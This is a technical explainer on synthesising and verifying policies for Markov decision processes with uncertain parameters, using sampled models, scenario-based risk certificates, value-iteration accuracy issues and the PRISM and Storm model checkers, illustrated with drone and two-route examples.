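# Synthesising and verifying policies under model uncertainty by probabilistic model checking of sampled models

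## Models, policies and the three probabilities in a guarantee

Probabilistic model checking is a family of algorithms that compute how likely a system is to meet its requirements. The input is a mathematical model that gives every random event a probability. For example, there might be a 2% chance that a transmitted packet is lost, or a 30% chance that a gust moves a drone one cell off course. Engineers apply the method to robots, aircraft, communication protocols and circuits. The algorithms can also search for a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, that makes success as likely as the model allows. In *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) use "verification" to mean checking a system under a given control strategy, and "synthesis" to mean finding a strategy that meets the requirement. They also point out that such proofs apply to the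 model, not the actual system.

The numbers in a model are often its least reliable part. Nobody knows tomorrow's wind, or the loss rate of a radio channel in a building that has no network yet. One approach is to treat the unknown numbers as random and sample many concrete models. The engineer runs the model checker on each, picks a single policy that does well across them, and then uses statistics to bound how often that policy will do badly in a model outside the sample. The resulting guarantee contains three probabilities, which are easy to confuse because they all relate to the same policy.

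### Markov decision processes and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, an initial state and a transition function T. For each state s and action a, T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′, and these probabilities sum to one over all s′. A run begins in the initial state. At each step, the policy selects an action and the next state is drawn at random according to T. A run may continue forever. The process is called "Markov" because the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the run reached that state.

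The simplest policies, called deterministic and memoryless, assign one fixed action to each state. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023), in *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish two kinds of randomised policy. A behavioural policy draws an action at random each time the run visits a state. A mixed policy draws one deterministic policy at random before the run starts and follows it to the end. The two can perform differently even in a single MDP. Suppose that in some state one action leads back to the same state and the other leads to the goal, and that a fair coin decides between them. From that state, a mixed policy reaches the goal with probability 0.5 because it tosses the coin only once, while a behavioural policy reaches it with probability 1 because it tosses again at every visit.

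A policy may also have memory, so that its choice depends on the whole history of states and actions. For example, if a drone has drifted east on four moves out of five, that is evidence about the wind that a memoryless policy cannot use.

Once the policy is fixed, the MDP has no choices left and becomes a Markov chain. The reachability probability is the probability that a run of this chain ever enters a set of target states. The reach-avoid probability is the probability that it enters the target without first entering an unsafe state. Modellers usually reduce reach-avoid to plain reachability by making every unsafe state impossible to leave.

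### What a model checker computes

For a fixed policy the reachability probabilities solve a system of linear equations, one for each state. A target state has value 1, a state with no path to the target has value 0, and every other state has the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, work through a chain small enough to do by hand. State 1 moves to state 2 with probability x and otherwise to a dead end; state 2 moves back to state 1 with probability y and otherwise to the target. The equations are

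p₁ = x·p₂ and p₂ = y·p₁ + (1 − y),

and substituting one into the other gives p₁ = x(1 − y)/(1 − xy). With x = 0.9 and y = 0.5, a run from state 1 reaches the target with probability of about 0.82.

When the policy is not yet fixed, the value of a state is the maximum of that weighted average over the available actions, so the equations are no longer linear. Value iteration is a common way to solve them. It starts with 1 for target states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly applies the right-hand sides until the values change by less than a set tolerance. The result is the highest probability of reaching the target that any policy can achieve. In a single MDP, some memoryless deterministic policy always achieves this probability, so neither randomisation nor memory helps.

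The work on sampled models relies on two model checkers, PRISM and Storm. Both can evaluate a policy that the user supplies or find the best policy. When used this way, they need a numerical value for every entry of T.

### The drone and the wind

In a parametric MDP, the entries of T are expressions instead of numbers, and these expressions contain unknown parameters, written together as θ. Substituting a value for θ gives an ordinary MDP, so a parametric MDP represents a family of MDPs with the same states and actions. Authors commonly assume that θ changes how likely a transition is but never makes a possible transition impossible.

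*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example, in which a drone has to carry a payload from one end of a valley to the other without hitting obstacles. The valley is divided into a three-dimensional grid, and each state records the drone's position, the current weather (sunny or stormy) and the general wind direction. The six actions are the four compass directions, up and down. An action moves the drone one cell in the chosen direction, and the wind moves it one cell downwind with a probability that depends on the wind speed. The parameters describe how the weather affects the drone in different zones of the valley and how the weather may change during the day. In the experiments, the model had 900 parameters and around 10,000 states.

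A single parameter here appears in many transitions. If the wind in a zone is strong today, it is strong in every cell of that zone, whichever way the drone is heading. The uncertainty about the transition probabilities is therefore shared, and anyone who learned the drift probability in one cell would also learn something about the next cell. For a given θ, each move is still a separate random event, so individual gusts do not depend on one another.

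A common shortcut is to give each transition its own interval of possible probabilities and let them all vary independently. The worst case then includes combinations of probabilities that cannot occur. Rickard and colleagues observe that the wind may push a drone left into one obstacle or right into another, but is unlikely to do both. In a network protocol, the channel's loss rate is the same whether the sender is probing the line or transmitting data. An analysis that lets the two rates differ may fail to confirm a quality of service that the protocol provides.

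An uncertain parametric MDP is a parametric MDP together with a probability distribution P over θ. For the drone, P describes how common each kind of weather is, and historical records can supply draws from it. The statistical methods require only independent draws from P, not a formula for it.

Given P, we can calculate what proportion of the models are good. Badings and colleagues give the example of a small Markov chain with one parameter, uniform between 0 and 1, and the requirement that the probability of reaching a certain state be at most 0.13. The requirement holds when the parameter is between 0.13 and 0.525 or between 0.89 and 1. These intervals have a total probability of 0.505, so slightly more than half of the models pass. Because the passing models do not form one block, checking only the two ends of a parameter's range can mislead.

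### A two-route example

A much smaller model shows how uncertainty about θ affects the choice of a policy. Its initial state has two actions. "Left" reaches the goal with probability θ and "right" reaches it with probability 1 − θ; otherwise the run fails. The parameter θ is uniform on [0.2, 0.8]. For example, the actions could be paths on either side of a ridge, where a wind that clears one path blocks the other.

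| Policy | Success probability for a given θ | Worst model | Average over models | Share of models below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | θ | 0.2 | 0.5 | one half |
| Fifty-fifty | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| Best choice for a known θ | the larger of θ and 1 − θ | 0.5 | 0.65 | none |

The fifty-fifty policy succeeds with probability ½θ + ½(1 − θ) = 0.5, whatever θ is. Always-left and always-right have the same average, but each falls to 0.2 in its worst model. A deterministic policy is good enough in any one of these models, but only a randomised policy can guarantee more than 0.2 across the family. This guarantee depends on the link between the two routes. Replacing the link with two independent intervals, with left and right each anywhere in [0.2, 0.8], would allow both routes to have success probability 0.2 at once, so every policy's worst case would be 0.2.

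The last row of the table belongs to a different problem. It uses a per-model policy, which is computed separately for each model and so requires the value of θ when the policy is chosen. Badings and colleagues study this case for the drone, assuming that the operator observes the weather on the day and adapts the strategy to it. A single policy has to be used in every model without knowledge of θ. In the two-route example, not knowing θ worsens the average result by the difference between 0.65 and 0.5.

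### Chance within a run, over models and over samples

The policy is π, and V(π, θ) is its reachability probability in the model with parameter θ. Even with π and θ fixed, the gusts are random and the drone sometimes fails to arrive. The performance level λ is a lower bound on V(π, θ), so it concerns the randomness within a run.

Now let θ vary according to P. The value V(π, θ) varies with it, and in some models it may lie below λ. The probability of drawing such a model is the risk:

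r(π, λ) = P{θ : V(π, θ) < λ}.

The always-left policy has risk (λ − 0.2)/0.6 when λ is between 0.2 and 0.8, which gives 0.1 at λ = 0.26 and 0.5 at λ = 0.5. The fifty-fifty policy has risk 0 when λ is at most 0.5 and risk 1 when λ is higher. Raising λ can never lower the risk, so a performance level is of little use without its risk. The symbol ε denotes an upper bound on the risk.

If P is unknown, nobody can calculate the risk exactly, so the bound has to come from N sampled models, which can be unrepresentative. Suppose an engineer tests always-left in ten sampled models. The policy falls short of 0.26 in a tenth of all models, but the probability that the sample includes none of these is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35. The engineer would therefore see the policy reach 0.26 in all ten models in about one such experiment out of three. The symbol β is the permitted probability that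 the sample makes the stated bound on the risk false, and 1 − β is the confidence.

Put together, the guarantee is

Pᴺ{ P{θ : V(π, θ) < λ} ≤ ε } ≥ 1 − β,

where the outer Pᴺ is the probability over N independent draws from P. In words: with probability at least 1 − β over the N samples, the probability over θ that π achieves less than λ is at most ε. The level λ often comes out of the samples too, for instance as the lowest value that the policy reached in any of them, and another draw would have given another λ. The outer probability has to cover this variation as well.

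Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, obtained such a guarantee for a drone of the same kind, with λ = 0.71, ε = 0.027 and β = 0.01. They derived it from 300 sampled environments that they had not used to compute the policy. The guarantee means that we can be 99% confident that, if we draw a new environment, there is at most a 2.7% chance that this policy's probability of reaching the target safely is below 0.71. The 99% describes the procedure. If other teams repeated the whole procedure with fresh samples, each would get a statement that is either true or false, and on average at least 99 in 100 of those statements would be true.

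Schnitzer and colleagues checked this bound by running the policy in 1,000 further environments. It fell below 0.71 in 0.3% of them, about a ninth of the proportion the bound allows. Part of that margin comes from requiring 99% confidence. The rest arises because they knew each sampled environment only from recorded runs, so they had to use cautious estimates of V.

Some guarantees with a confidence attached have a different form. In the later paper *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026) consider a Mars rover that receives its commands over two unreliable satellite channels. The probability that a command gets through is v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the reliabilities of the channels and the known weights v₁ and v₂ depend on the rover's position. There is one rover and one true θ, which they estimate from recorded transitions. The result is a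 lower bound, with a stated confidence, on the policy's performance in that one unknown model. This guarantee contains a λ and a β but no ε, because no further θ will be drawn.

### What the guarantee implies for one mission

An operator may want a single number: the chance that the next mission succeeds, before anyone has seen the weather. Suppose that the bound on the risk holds. With probability at least 1 − ε the fresh environment is one in which the policy achieves λ or more. In the remaining environments its success probability could be anything, and the safe assumption is zero. The mission therefore succeeds with probability at least

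(1 − ε)λ.

For the drone, this is 0.973 × 0.71, or about 0.69. This figure holds if the certificate is true. The procedure yields a true certificate at least 99 times in 100, and this confidence is stated separately rather than multiplied into the product.

The product (1 − ε)λ is a lower bound and can be far below the actual average. For always-left, the product is largest at λ = 0.4, where the risk is one third and the bound is about 0.27, but the actual average is 0.5. The bound is lower because it leaves out whatever the policy achieves above λ in good models and everything it achieves in bad ones.

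The single number also cannot replace the pair. A success rate of 0.69 could describe a drone that has a 69% chance of arriving every day, or one that always arrives on 69% of days and never on the others. The difference matters to an operator who can wait for better weather. It also matters for repeated missions, because two flights on the same day share one θ. With always-left, the chance that two runs both fail is 0.25 if each uses a freshly drawn model and 0.28 if both use the same one.

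### Origins and notation

This line of work combines methods that already existed. Parametric model checking dates from 2004, when Conrado Daws published a symbolic method for Markov chains with unknown probabilities. As Jansen and colleagues recount, one of its first problems was to write the reachability probability as a closed formula in the parameters. The early algorithms could handle only a few parameters, but *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016) reported results for models with millions of states and thousands of parametric transitions. Robust MDPs, in which one optimises a policy against the worst transition probabilities in a given set, took shape in operations research in 2005 with papers by Garud Iyengar and by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui. The statistics come from control engineering, where Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi set out the scenario approach in 2006.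 This approach imposes a constraint only for sampled values of an unknown quantity, then bounds the probability that the solution violates the constraint for a new value. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019; published at a conference in 2020) applied the scenario approach to MDPs with random parameters. Badings and colleagues then simplified the method and corrected an error in one of its bounds. Both papers concern per-model policies. Rickard and colleagues moved to a single policy, and Schnitzer and colleagues to environments known only from data.

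These papers do not share a notation, and some of the clashes are dangerous.

| Quantity | Symbol used here | Rickard and colleagues | Schnitzer and colleagues (2024) | Badings and colleagues | Cubuktepe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown parameters | θ | v | θ | u | u |
| Performance level | λ | λ | J̃ | λ | λ |
| Bound on the risk | ε | ε | ε | 1 − η | ν |
| Permitted chance that the bound is false | β | β | η | 1 − β | α |

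A β of 0.99 means 99% confidence in the paper by Badings and colleagues, but only 1% confidence in the notation of Rickard and colleagues, where the confidence is 1 − β.

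## Stating the claim, drawing the models and checking each one

What a certificate means depends on whether the system will know θ when it chooses its actions. If it will, per-model policies are possible, and the claim is that for most θ some good policy exists. If it will not, the claim is that a single policy is good for most θ. In symbols:

- per-model claim: P{θ : max over π of V(π, θ) ≥ λ} ≥ 1 − ε
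- single-policy claim: P{θ : V(π, θ) ≥ λ} ≥ 1 − ε, for one π chosen in advance

If one fixed policy reaches λ in a model, then some policy does, so the single-policy claim implies the per-model claim. The converse is false, and the gap between the two claims can be large.

### The two claims in the two-route example

In the two-route example, going left succeeds with probability θ and going right with probability 1 − θ, where θ is uniform on [0.2, 0.8]. The target success probability is λ = 0.6. An operator who knows θ takes the better route and meets the target whenever θ is at most 0.4 or at least 0.6. These ranges have a total length of 0.4 in an interval of length 0.6, so a suitable policy exists for two thirds of the models.

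Now suppose that nobody knows θ, and the policy goes left with probability q. It succeeds with probability qθ + (1 − q)(1 − θ). For q above one half, this is at least 0.6 exactly when

θ ≥ 0.5 + 0.1/(2q − 1).

The right-hand side is smallest at q = 1, where it equals 0.6, so the always-left policy meets the target in one third of the models. At q = 0.75 the right-hand side rises to 0.7 and the share drops to one sixth. Values of q below one half give symmetric results, and the fifty-fifty policy never gets above 0.5. So no single policy meets the target in more than one third of the models.

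The gap depends heavily on λ. At λ = 0.5 there is no gap, because the fifty-fifty policy meets the target in every model. At λ = 0.51, about 97% of the models have a policy that meets the target, but the best single policy meets it in only 48%.

Rickard and colleagues call the per-model guarantee "existential" for this reason. In their drone experiment with uniformly distributed weather, they sampled 200 models and solved each one separately. The lowest success probability was 0.301. The single policy they computed for the same problem had a success probability of 0.195 in its worst sampled model.

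### Which systems fit which claim

The per-model claim suits a drone whose operator measures the weather before take-off. The measurement must determine θ precisely, and there must be time to solve the resulting model. Time is a minor obstacle, since Rickard and colleagues needed 978 seconds for their 200 drone models, or about five seconds each. The operator can also keep the drone on the ground if the best achievable probability that morning is below λ, an option the formula does not show. The per-model claim is also useful at the design stage, for working out how many days a year the aircraft could fly the mission.

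The single-policy claim suits a network protocol whose code is released before anyone has measured the radio channel, or a household robot that runs the same controller in thousands of homes. The operator of such a system does not find out which models are bad. A policy with memory that estimates θ during the run and adapts still counts as a single policy, because its designers fix the rule for adapting in advance. It is a mistake to quote a per-model figure for a system that has to guess θ, because a policy computed for one day's weather can do badly in another's.

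The distinction disappears in models where the engineer does not control the choices, such as the order in which a network delivers messages. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) note in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that verification normally treats such choices as adversarial. The model checker then computes the minimum of V over all policies. If that minimum is at least λ in most models, every policy is good in those models, so nobody needs to know θ.

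### Writing the transitions as expressions

Next, the engineer chooses the parameters. In PRISM's modelling language, a command has a guard, which is a condition on the current state, and a list of possible updates with a probability for each. For example, when the drone flies north in zone 3, a command could move it one cell north with probability 1 − w₃, or one cell north and one cell east with probability w₃. The parameter w₃ appears in the commands for every cell of that zone.

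A reasonable default is to use one parameter for each physical cause that can vary separately. If each cell has its own parameter, neighbouring cells can have unrelated winds. A single parameter for the whole valley rules out a calm zone behind a ridge, so a policy that detours through that zone would gain nothing in the model.

The expressions must also yield valid probabilities for every θ that can occur. An expression such as 0.1 + w exceeds 1 when w is 0.95, and nobody will notice this by eye among thousands of draws. PRISM checks by default that each probability lies between 0 and 1 and that the probabilities in each command sum to 1. Its manual strongly recommends leaving these checks on.

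Users of Storm can write the model in Python instead. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, do this for a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. They write one function that lists the actions available in a state and another that returns the successor states with their probabilities. The Stormvogel library then explores every state reachable from the initial state. A reduced version of the game has 90 states and the full game about 22,500. The user must make sure the model has finitely many states, although the library stops at a configurable maximum size.

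### Where the draws of θ come from

The independent draws of θ can come from records, a simulator or a prior distribution, and the certificate applies to a different P in each case.

With records, each draw is a complete θ that occurred, such as the wind in every zone on one day, so the links between zones are correct without any modelling. However, records are often scarce and not independent. A storm that lasts three days produces three nearly identical values of θ, so 300 consecutive days contain less information than 300 days spread at random over thirty years. Resampling does not help. If an engineer draws 10,000 times with replacement from forty recorded days, the draws will be independent, but the certificate will concern a day picked from those forty, not a day next spring. Records also usually contain gusts or lost packets rather than θ itself, so someone has to estimate θ from them,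 and this adds an error that needs separate treatment.

A simulator can supply as many independent draws as computing time allows. The risk in the certificate is then the probability that the simulator produces a bad environment. If the simulator generates too few storms, P gives storms too little probability, and the confidence 1 − β does not account for this error. More draws make the statement about the simulator more precise but do not correct the error.

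A prior is a distribution that someone writes down from expert judgement or for lack of anything better. The dependence between parameters needs particular care. Suppose a valley has ten zones, each stormy on 20% of days. If one weather system covers the valley, all ten zones are stormy together on 20% of days. A program that draws each zone separately will produce such a day about once in ten million draws. The sample will have the right frequency of storms in each zone but almost no days when all ten are stormy, and those days matter most.

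The choice of distribution can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. Rickard and colleagues computed a single policy for the drone under each of three wind distributions. The lowest success probability across the sampled models was 0.195 when all weather conditions were equally likely, 0.102 when wind towards the west was twice as likely as in other directions, and 0.444 when wind towards the north was twice as likely. A certificate should therefore state where its samples came from, alongside λ, ε and β, because the guarantee no longer holds if future environments come from a different distribution.

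### One graph for every draw

The graph of a model records which transitions have positive probability, but not how large the probabilities are. A set of parameter values is graph-preserving if it gives every transition of the parametric model a positive probability.

A drone hovers in front of a gap between two obstacles and can either dash or creep forward. If it dashes, it gets through with probability 0.7 and otherwise crashes. At each step of creeping, a headwind holds it in place with probability θ. If it does move, it gets through with probability 0.9 and otherwise crashes. The model has three states (gap, goal and crash). When the drone creeps, it stays at the gap with probability θ, reaches the goal with probability 0.9(1 − θ) and crashes with probability 0.1(1 − θ).

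For every θ below 1 the drone eventually moves, so a policy that always creeps succeeds with probability 0.9. At θ = 1 the drone never moves, and the success probability drops to 0. Sampled models with θ = 0.99 or 0.9999 still give 0.9, so checking them does not reveal the drop.

A shared graph also saves work, because the engineer can build the state space once and replace only the numbers for each draw. Before any numerical calculation, PRISM runs graph algorithms that find the states where the probability is exactly 0 or exactly 1. These states depend only on the graph, so they are the same for every graph-preserving θ.

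The statistics are valid even if the sampled models have different graphs. Rickard and colleagues require only that each draw gives a well-defined MDP, and an engineer can rebuild and analyse each model separately if the graphs differ. But a different graph often indicates a mistake. If a drone made 20 moves in a zone without drifting, the observed frequency of drift is zero, and using that frequency as the probability makes drift impossible in the model. An engineer can easily check each draw by comparing its positive-probability transitions with those of the parametric model. If a transition really does have zero probability, as on days when the headwind blocks the gap completely, the draw belongs in the sample and needs its own graph analysis.

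### Setting the performance level

The engineer can fix λ before looking at any results or derive it from the samples. Fixing it makes sense when there is an external requirement, such as a customer's demand for a success probability of 0.9. The engineer then counts the sampled models in which the policy falls short. To find out what the drone can achieve, the engineer can derive λ from the samples instead. Rickard and colleagues look for the policy whose lowest success probability across the sampled models is highest, and use that probability as λ.

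Either procedure can support a valid certificate, but each needs a different formula. Suppose an engineer tests always-left in ten sampled models and sets λ to the lowest success probability observed. None of the ten models falls below λ, but this is no evidence for λ, because the engineer chose λ to ensure it. A newly sampled model is as likely as any of the ten to be the lowest of all eleven, so it falls below λ with probability 1/11, or about 9%, averaged over samples.

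The same problem arises in a milder form when an engineer tries λ = 0.9, dislikes the result and tries 0.8 on the same models. The samples have then influenced the choice of level, so the engineer has to use a bound that allows for this or draw new models.

### Value iteration, step by step

Once θ has a value, the problem is ordinary model checking. With θ = 0.9, a drone that creeps at the gap stays there with probability 0.9, reaches the goal with probability 0.09 and crashes with probability 0.01. The correct maximum probability of reaching the goal is 0.9, achieved by always creeping. The table shows how value iteration updates the gap's value, which starts at 0 and becomes the larger of the two action values at each step.

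| Step | Dash | Creep | Value at the gap | Change | Distance from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.018 | 0.162 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.754 | 0.754 | 0.016 | 0.146 |
| 9 | 0.7 | 0.814 | 0.814 | 0.0096 | 0.086 |

In step 2, for example, creeping is worth 0.09 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.72. Under the usual stopping rule with a threshold of 0.01, the calculation ends at step 9 and returns 0.814. The error is 0.086, so the threshold is not a measure of the answer's accuracy.

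From step 2 onwards, the remaining distance in this model is nine times the last change. For a general θ the factor is θ/(1 − θ), so the same threshold gives different accuracy in different sampled models. At θ = 0.999999, step 2 raises the value from 0.7 to 0.7000002. This relative change of about 3 in 10 million is below the usual threshold of one in a million, so the calculation stops with an error of 0.2. A drone that hovers for a million steps is unrealistic. If the requirement includes a deadline of k steps, k rounds of updating give the answer and no stopping rule is needed.

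In 2014, Haddad and Monmege's *Reachability in MDPs* drew attention to the missing stopping criterion in value iteration. Hartmanns and Kaminski give a five-state example in which a threshold of 0.05 produces a result of 0.42 instead of 0.5, and they stress that the threshold has no formal relation to the final error. The early counterexamples were artificial, but later work also found the problem in benchmarks and real case studies. On most models, however, value iteration converges fast enough for the result to be accurate.

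Starting from 0, value iteration approaches the true value from below. If the claim is that the policy reaches the goal with probability at least λ, and the engineer computes that probability directly, stopping too early can only make the policy look worse than it is, apart from rounding errors. If the engineer instead computes the probability of a crash and subtracts it from one, stopping too early can make the policy look better than it is. For the policy that always creeps, the crash probability is 0.01 after one step and 0.019 after two. The change is now 0.009, so the calculation stops. The engineer concludes that the drone gets through with probability 0.981, when the correct figure is 0.9.

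### Methods that bound the error

Interval iteration adds a second sequence that approaches the true value from above, starting with the value 1 at every state that might reach the target. For the drone at the gap, the upper values are 0.99 after one step, 0.981 after two, and so on down towards 0.9. The true value always lies between the two sequences. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the algorithm continues until they differ by at most 0.02 and returns the midpoint. After 27 steps, the bounds are 0.887 and 0.906, and the midpoint is 0.896.

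The upper sequence can get stuck. Suppose the drone may also hover, which always leaves it at the gap. The upper value of hovering equals the gap's previous upper value, so it starts at 1 and stays there. The cause is an end component, a group of states in which some policy can remain forever. Interval iteration has to find these groups beforehand and merge each into a single state, which takes up memory in large models. This does not happen when the engineer evaluates a fixed policy, because the resulting Markov chain contains no choices. The engineer then only has to set the value to 0 in all states that cannot reach the target.

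*Sound Value Iteration* (2018) computes an upper bound in a different way. The algorithm tracks both the probability of having reached the target within k steps and the probability that the outcome is still undecided after k steps. For the drone that always creeps, these are 0.09 and 0.9 after one step. The outcome is therefore decided with probability 0.1, and nine tenths of that is the probability of having reached the goal. Since the gap is the only undecided state, the remaining 0.9 must split in the same ratio, so one step is enough to give the exact answer. With many undecided states, the ratio differs between states, and the smallest and largest ratios give a lower and an upper bound.

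Hartmanns and Kaminski's optimistic value iteration guesses an upper bound and then tries to prove it. It runs ordinary value iteration until the usual stopping rule is met, adds the permitted error to each value and applies one more update. If no value goes up, the guess is a valid upper bound, because further updates cannot take it below the true value. At step 9 the guess for the gap would be 0.824, which the update raises to 0.832, so the proof fails and the algorithm goes back to improving the lower values. Once the lower value has reached 0.895, the guess is 0.905. The update reduces it to 0.9045 and the proof succeeds. The method does not need to merge end components and adds only moderate overhead on most models.

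Exact rational arithmetic avoids the question of convergence, but it is slow and limited to smaller models. For a certificate based on thousands of samples, a sound lower bound on V for each model can usually be used in place of V. V reaches λ whenever the lower bound does, so a limit on how often the bound falls short of λ also limits the risk.

### What PRISM and Storm offer in 2026

Both tools are free and open source. The current version of PRISM, 4.11, dates from October 2026 (PRISM, 2026). Its default for MDPs is still plain value iteration. According to the manual page *Solution methods and options*, the calculation stops when the largest relative change falls below 10⁻⁶, or with an error message if that has not happened after 10,000 iterations. The user has to request interval iteration with the switch -ii. Policy iteration is also available, and version 4.11 gives the explicit engine,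 which stores states and transitions individually, a linear-programming method that solves for all values at once. The switch -exact turns on exact arithmetic for relatively small models. The new version can also export a computed policy together with the full model it induces, which makes the policy's behaviour easier to inspect.

When PRISM checks a large batch of draws, the models that hit the iteration limit are not a random sample of the batch. In the example of the gap, they are draws with a strong headwind. If a script skips them, the remaining models represent a distribution with fewer strong-headwind days than P. The engineer should rerun the skipped models with another method or count them as failures.

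The current version of Storm is 1.13.0, announced in May (Storm, 2026). *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes a modular design that lets users change the solver without changing the model. Storm accepts models written in PRISM's language. It implements the algorithm from *Sound Value Iteration*, and for exact results it combines policy iteration with rational arithmetic. Its main advantage for work with sampled models is the Python interface, which lets a single script draw θ, build the model, check it, extract the best policy and go on to the next draw. This loop fits Volk and colleagues' description of model checking as one step inside a larger program.

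Both tools can also analyse models whose probabilities are intervals. These models become important when the environments are known only from data. In 2023 Rickard and colleagues used Storm for their sampled MDPs but PRISM for the interval models. Storm has since extended its support for interval models, adding interval Markov chains in version 1.12.0 (March 2026) and step-bounded properties for interval chains and interval MDPs in version 1.13.0.

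## Computing one policy for all sampled models

The engineer now has N sampled values θ₁, …, θ_N and can evaluate any policy in each of the resulting models. The next task is to find a single policy that does well in all of them. The scenario program states this as an optimisation problem:

maximise λ over all policies π and levels λ, subject to V(π, θᵢ) ≥ λ for every i = 1, …, N.

For any policy, the highest permitted λ is the lowest of its N success probabilities. Solving the program therefore means finding the policy that maximises this minimum. The program replaces the problem the engineer wants to solve, which involves infinitely many values of θ and requires V(π, θ) to be at least λ for all of them except a set of probability at most ε.

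The lowest of the N per-model optima is an easily computed upper limit on λ, because no policy can do better in a model than the best policy for that model. The optimal policy for the sample with the lowest optimum is worth testing in all the other samples. If it does at least as well in each of them, it solves the program. This certainly happens when one policy is the best for every parameter value, which Arming, Bartocci and Sokolova (2017), in *SEA-PARAM*, call a dominant policy. In their example of a robot on a two-by-two grid, a dominant policy exists under one rule for what happens at the walls but not under another.

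The single drone policy that Rickard and colleagues computed for uniform weather falls well short of this limit, at 0.195 against 0.301. Nobody knows how much of the gap a better search could close and how much results from not knowing θ.

### Why two models are harder than one

In a single MDP, the best action in a state does not depend on how the run got there, so value iteration can treat each state separately. With two models, an action may help in one and harm in the other. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the policy does in all the other states.

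For example, suppose a run goes through a series of checkpoints. At each one, it either reaches the target or continues, and it fails if it continues past the last one. Each checkpoint i has a whole number vᵢ. Under action a, the run continues with probability 1/vᵢ in model 1 and with certainty in model 2, and action b does the reverse. The failure probability in model 1 is then the product of 1/vᵢ over the checkpoints where the policy chooses a, and in model 2 the product over those where it chooses b.

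With the numbers 2, 3 and 6, choosing a at the first two checkpoints and b at the third gives a failure probability of 1/6 in both models. No policy can do better in its worse model, because the two failure probabilities of a deterministic policy always multiply to 1/36. The numbers 2, 3 and 4 cannot be split into two groups with equal products, and the best deterministic policy fails with probability 1/4 in its worse model. Tossing a coin between this policy and the one with a and b swapped reduces this to 5/24, or about 0.208, which is still above the 0.204 that an equal split would have given.

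So an engineer who can find the best policy can also decide whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal products. That problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Raskin and Sankur (2014) used this construction in *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* to prove that deciding whether one policy can achieve given success probabilities in two known models is NP-hard. The result holds for policies with or without memory, even when the run never returns to a state it has left.

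The proof concerns finding exact optima in the hardest cases. A certificate can cover any fixed policy, optimal or not, so practical methods only look for a good one.

### What randomisation and memory add

In the two-route example, randomising raised the guaranteed success probability from 0.2 to 0.5. How a policy randomises also matters. For example, a drone might have to pass two forks, where only the left branch is open at both forks in one model and only the right in the other. Under a mixed policy, the drone tosses one coin at take-off and goes left twice or right twice, which succeeds with probability 0.5 in both models. Under a memoryless behavioural policy, it tosses a separate coin at each fork and cannot guarantee more than 0.25. A behavioural policy with memory also achieves 0.5, because the drone can repeat its first choice at the second fork.

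Memory is more valuable when a policy can use it to infer which model it is in. Suppose that θ in the two-route example is either 0.2 or 0.8, and that the drone can test the wind before it chooses a route. A test leads to a "calm" state with probability θ or a "gusty" state with probability 1 − θ, and then back to the start. A memoryless policy cannot use the result. A policy that tests once, then goes left after "calm" and right after "gusty", succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 in both models. Taking the majority result of three tests raises this to 0.74, and of five tests to 0.77. The success probability approaches 0.8 as the number of tests grows but never reaches it, so this problem has no best policy.

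Raskin and Sankur prove that in some models a policy with infinite memory beats every policy with finite memory, although finite memory can come as close as desired. They also show that if the probability of some outcome differs by d between two models, 2 ln(1/δ)/d² tests suffice to tell them apart with an error probability of at most δ. For δ = 0.01, that is 26 tests when the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, but about 23,000 when they are 0.50 and 0.52, which is far more than a real drone's battery would allow.

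Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective*, use packs of cards to show the difference between conclusive and inconclusive evidence. Suppose one card is missing from a pack of 52, and a player who has to name it may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as she likes. Each new card she sees rules out one answer, and after 51 different cards she is certain. If she instead has to name the one card that is duplicated, no draw rules out any answer. The card that has turned up most often is the best guess, but it may be wrong. Sampled models that share one graph resemble the pack with the duplicate, because every transition in the graph is possible in every model and so no single observation can exclude a model.

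### Multiple-environment MDPs and partial observation

A multiple-environment MDP is a finite set of MDPs that have the same states and actions and must all be controlled by one policy. Raskin and Sankur introduced the idea with the example of a medical treatment that must work for two groups of patients whom doctors cannot tell apart. The scenario program with N samples is a problem of this kind with N environments, but Rickard and colleagues want a policy for environments outside the set.

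This problem is also closely related to planning under partial observation. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the policy receives an observation that may not reveal the full state. An engineer could make the index of the sampled model a hidden part of the state and use a POMDP solver. But a POMDP needs a probability for each hidden state, and the solver maximises the average over them. If θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8 are equally likely, every policy in the original two-route example has an average of 0.5, so the solver could return always-left, whose worst case is 0.2, instead of the fifty-fifty policy.

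Raskin and Sankur described their multiple-environment MDPs as a special class of POMDPs. Chatterjee and colleagues disagree, because an adversary chooses the environment in a multiple-environment MDP, and a POMDP cannot express that. As evidence, they point out that deterministic policies are always sufficient in a POMDP, while a multiple-environment MDP can require randomisation.

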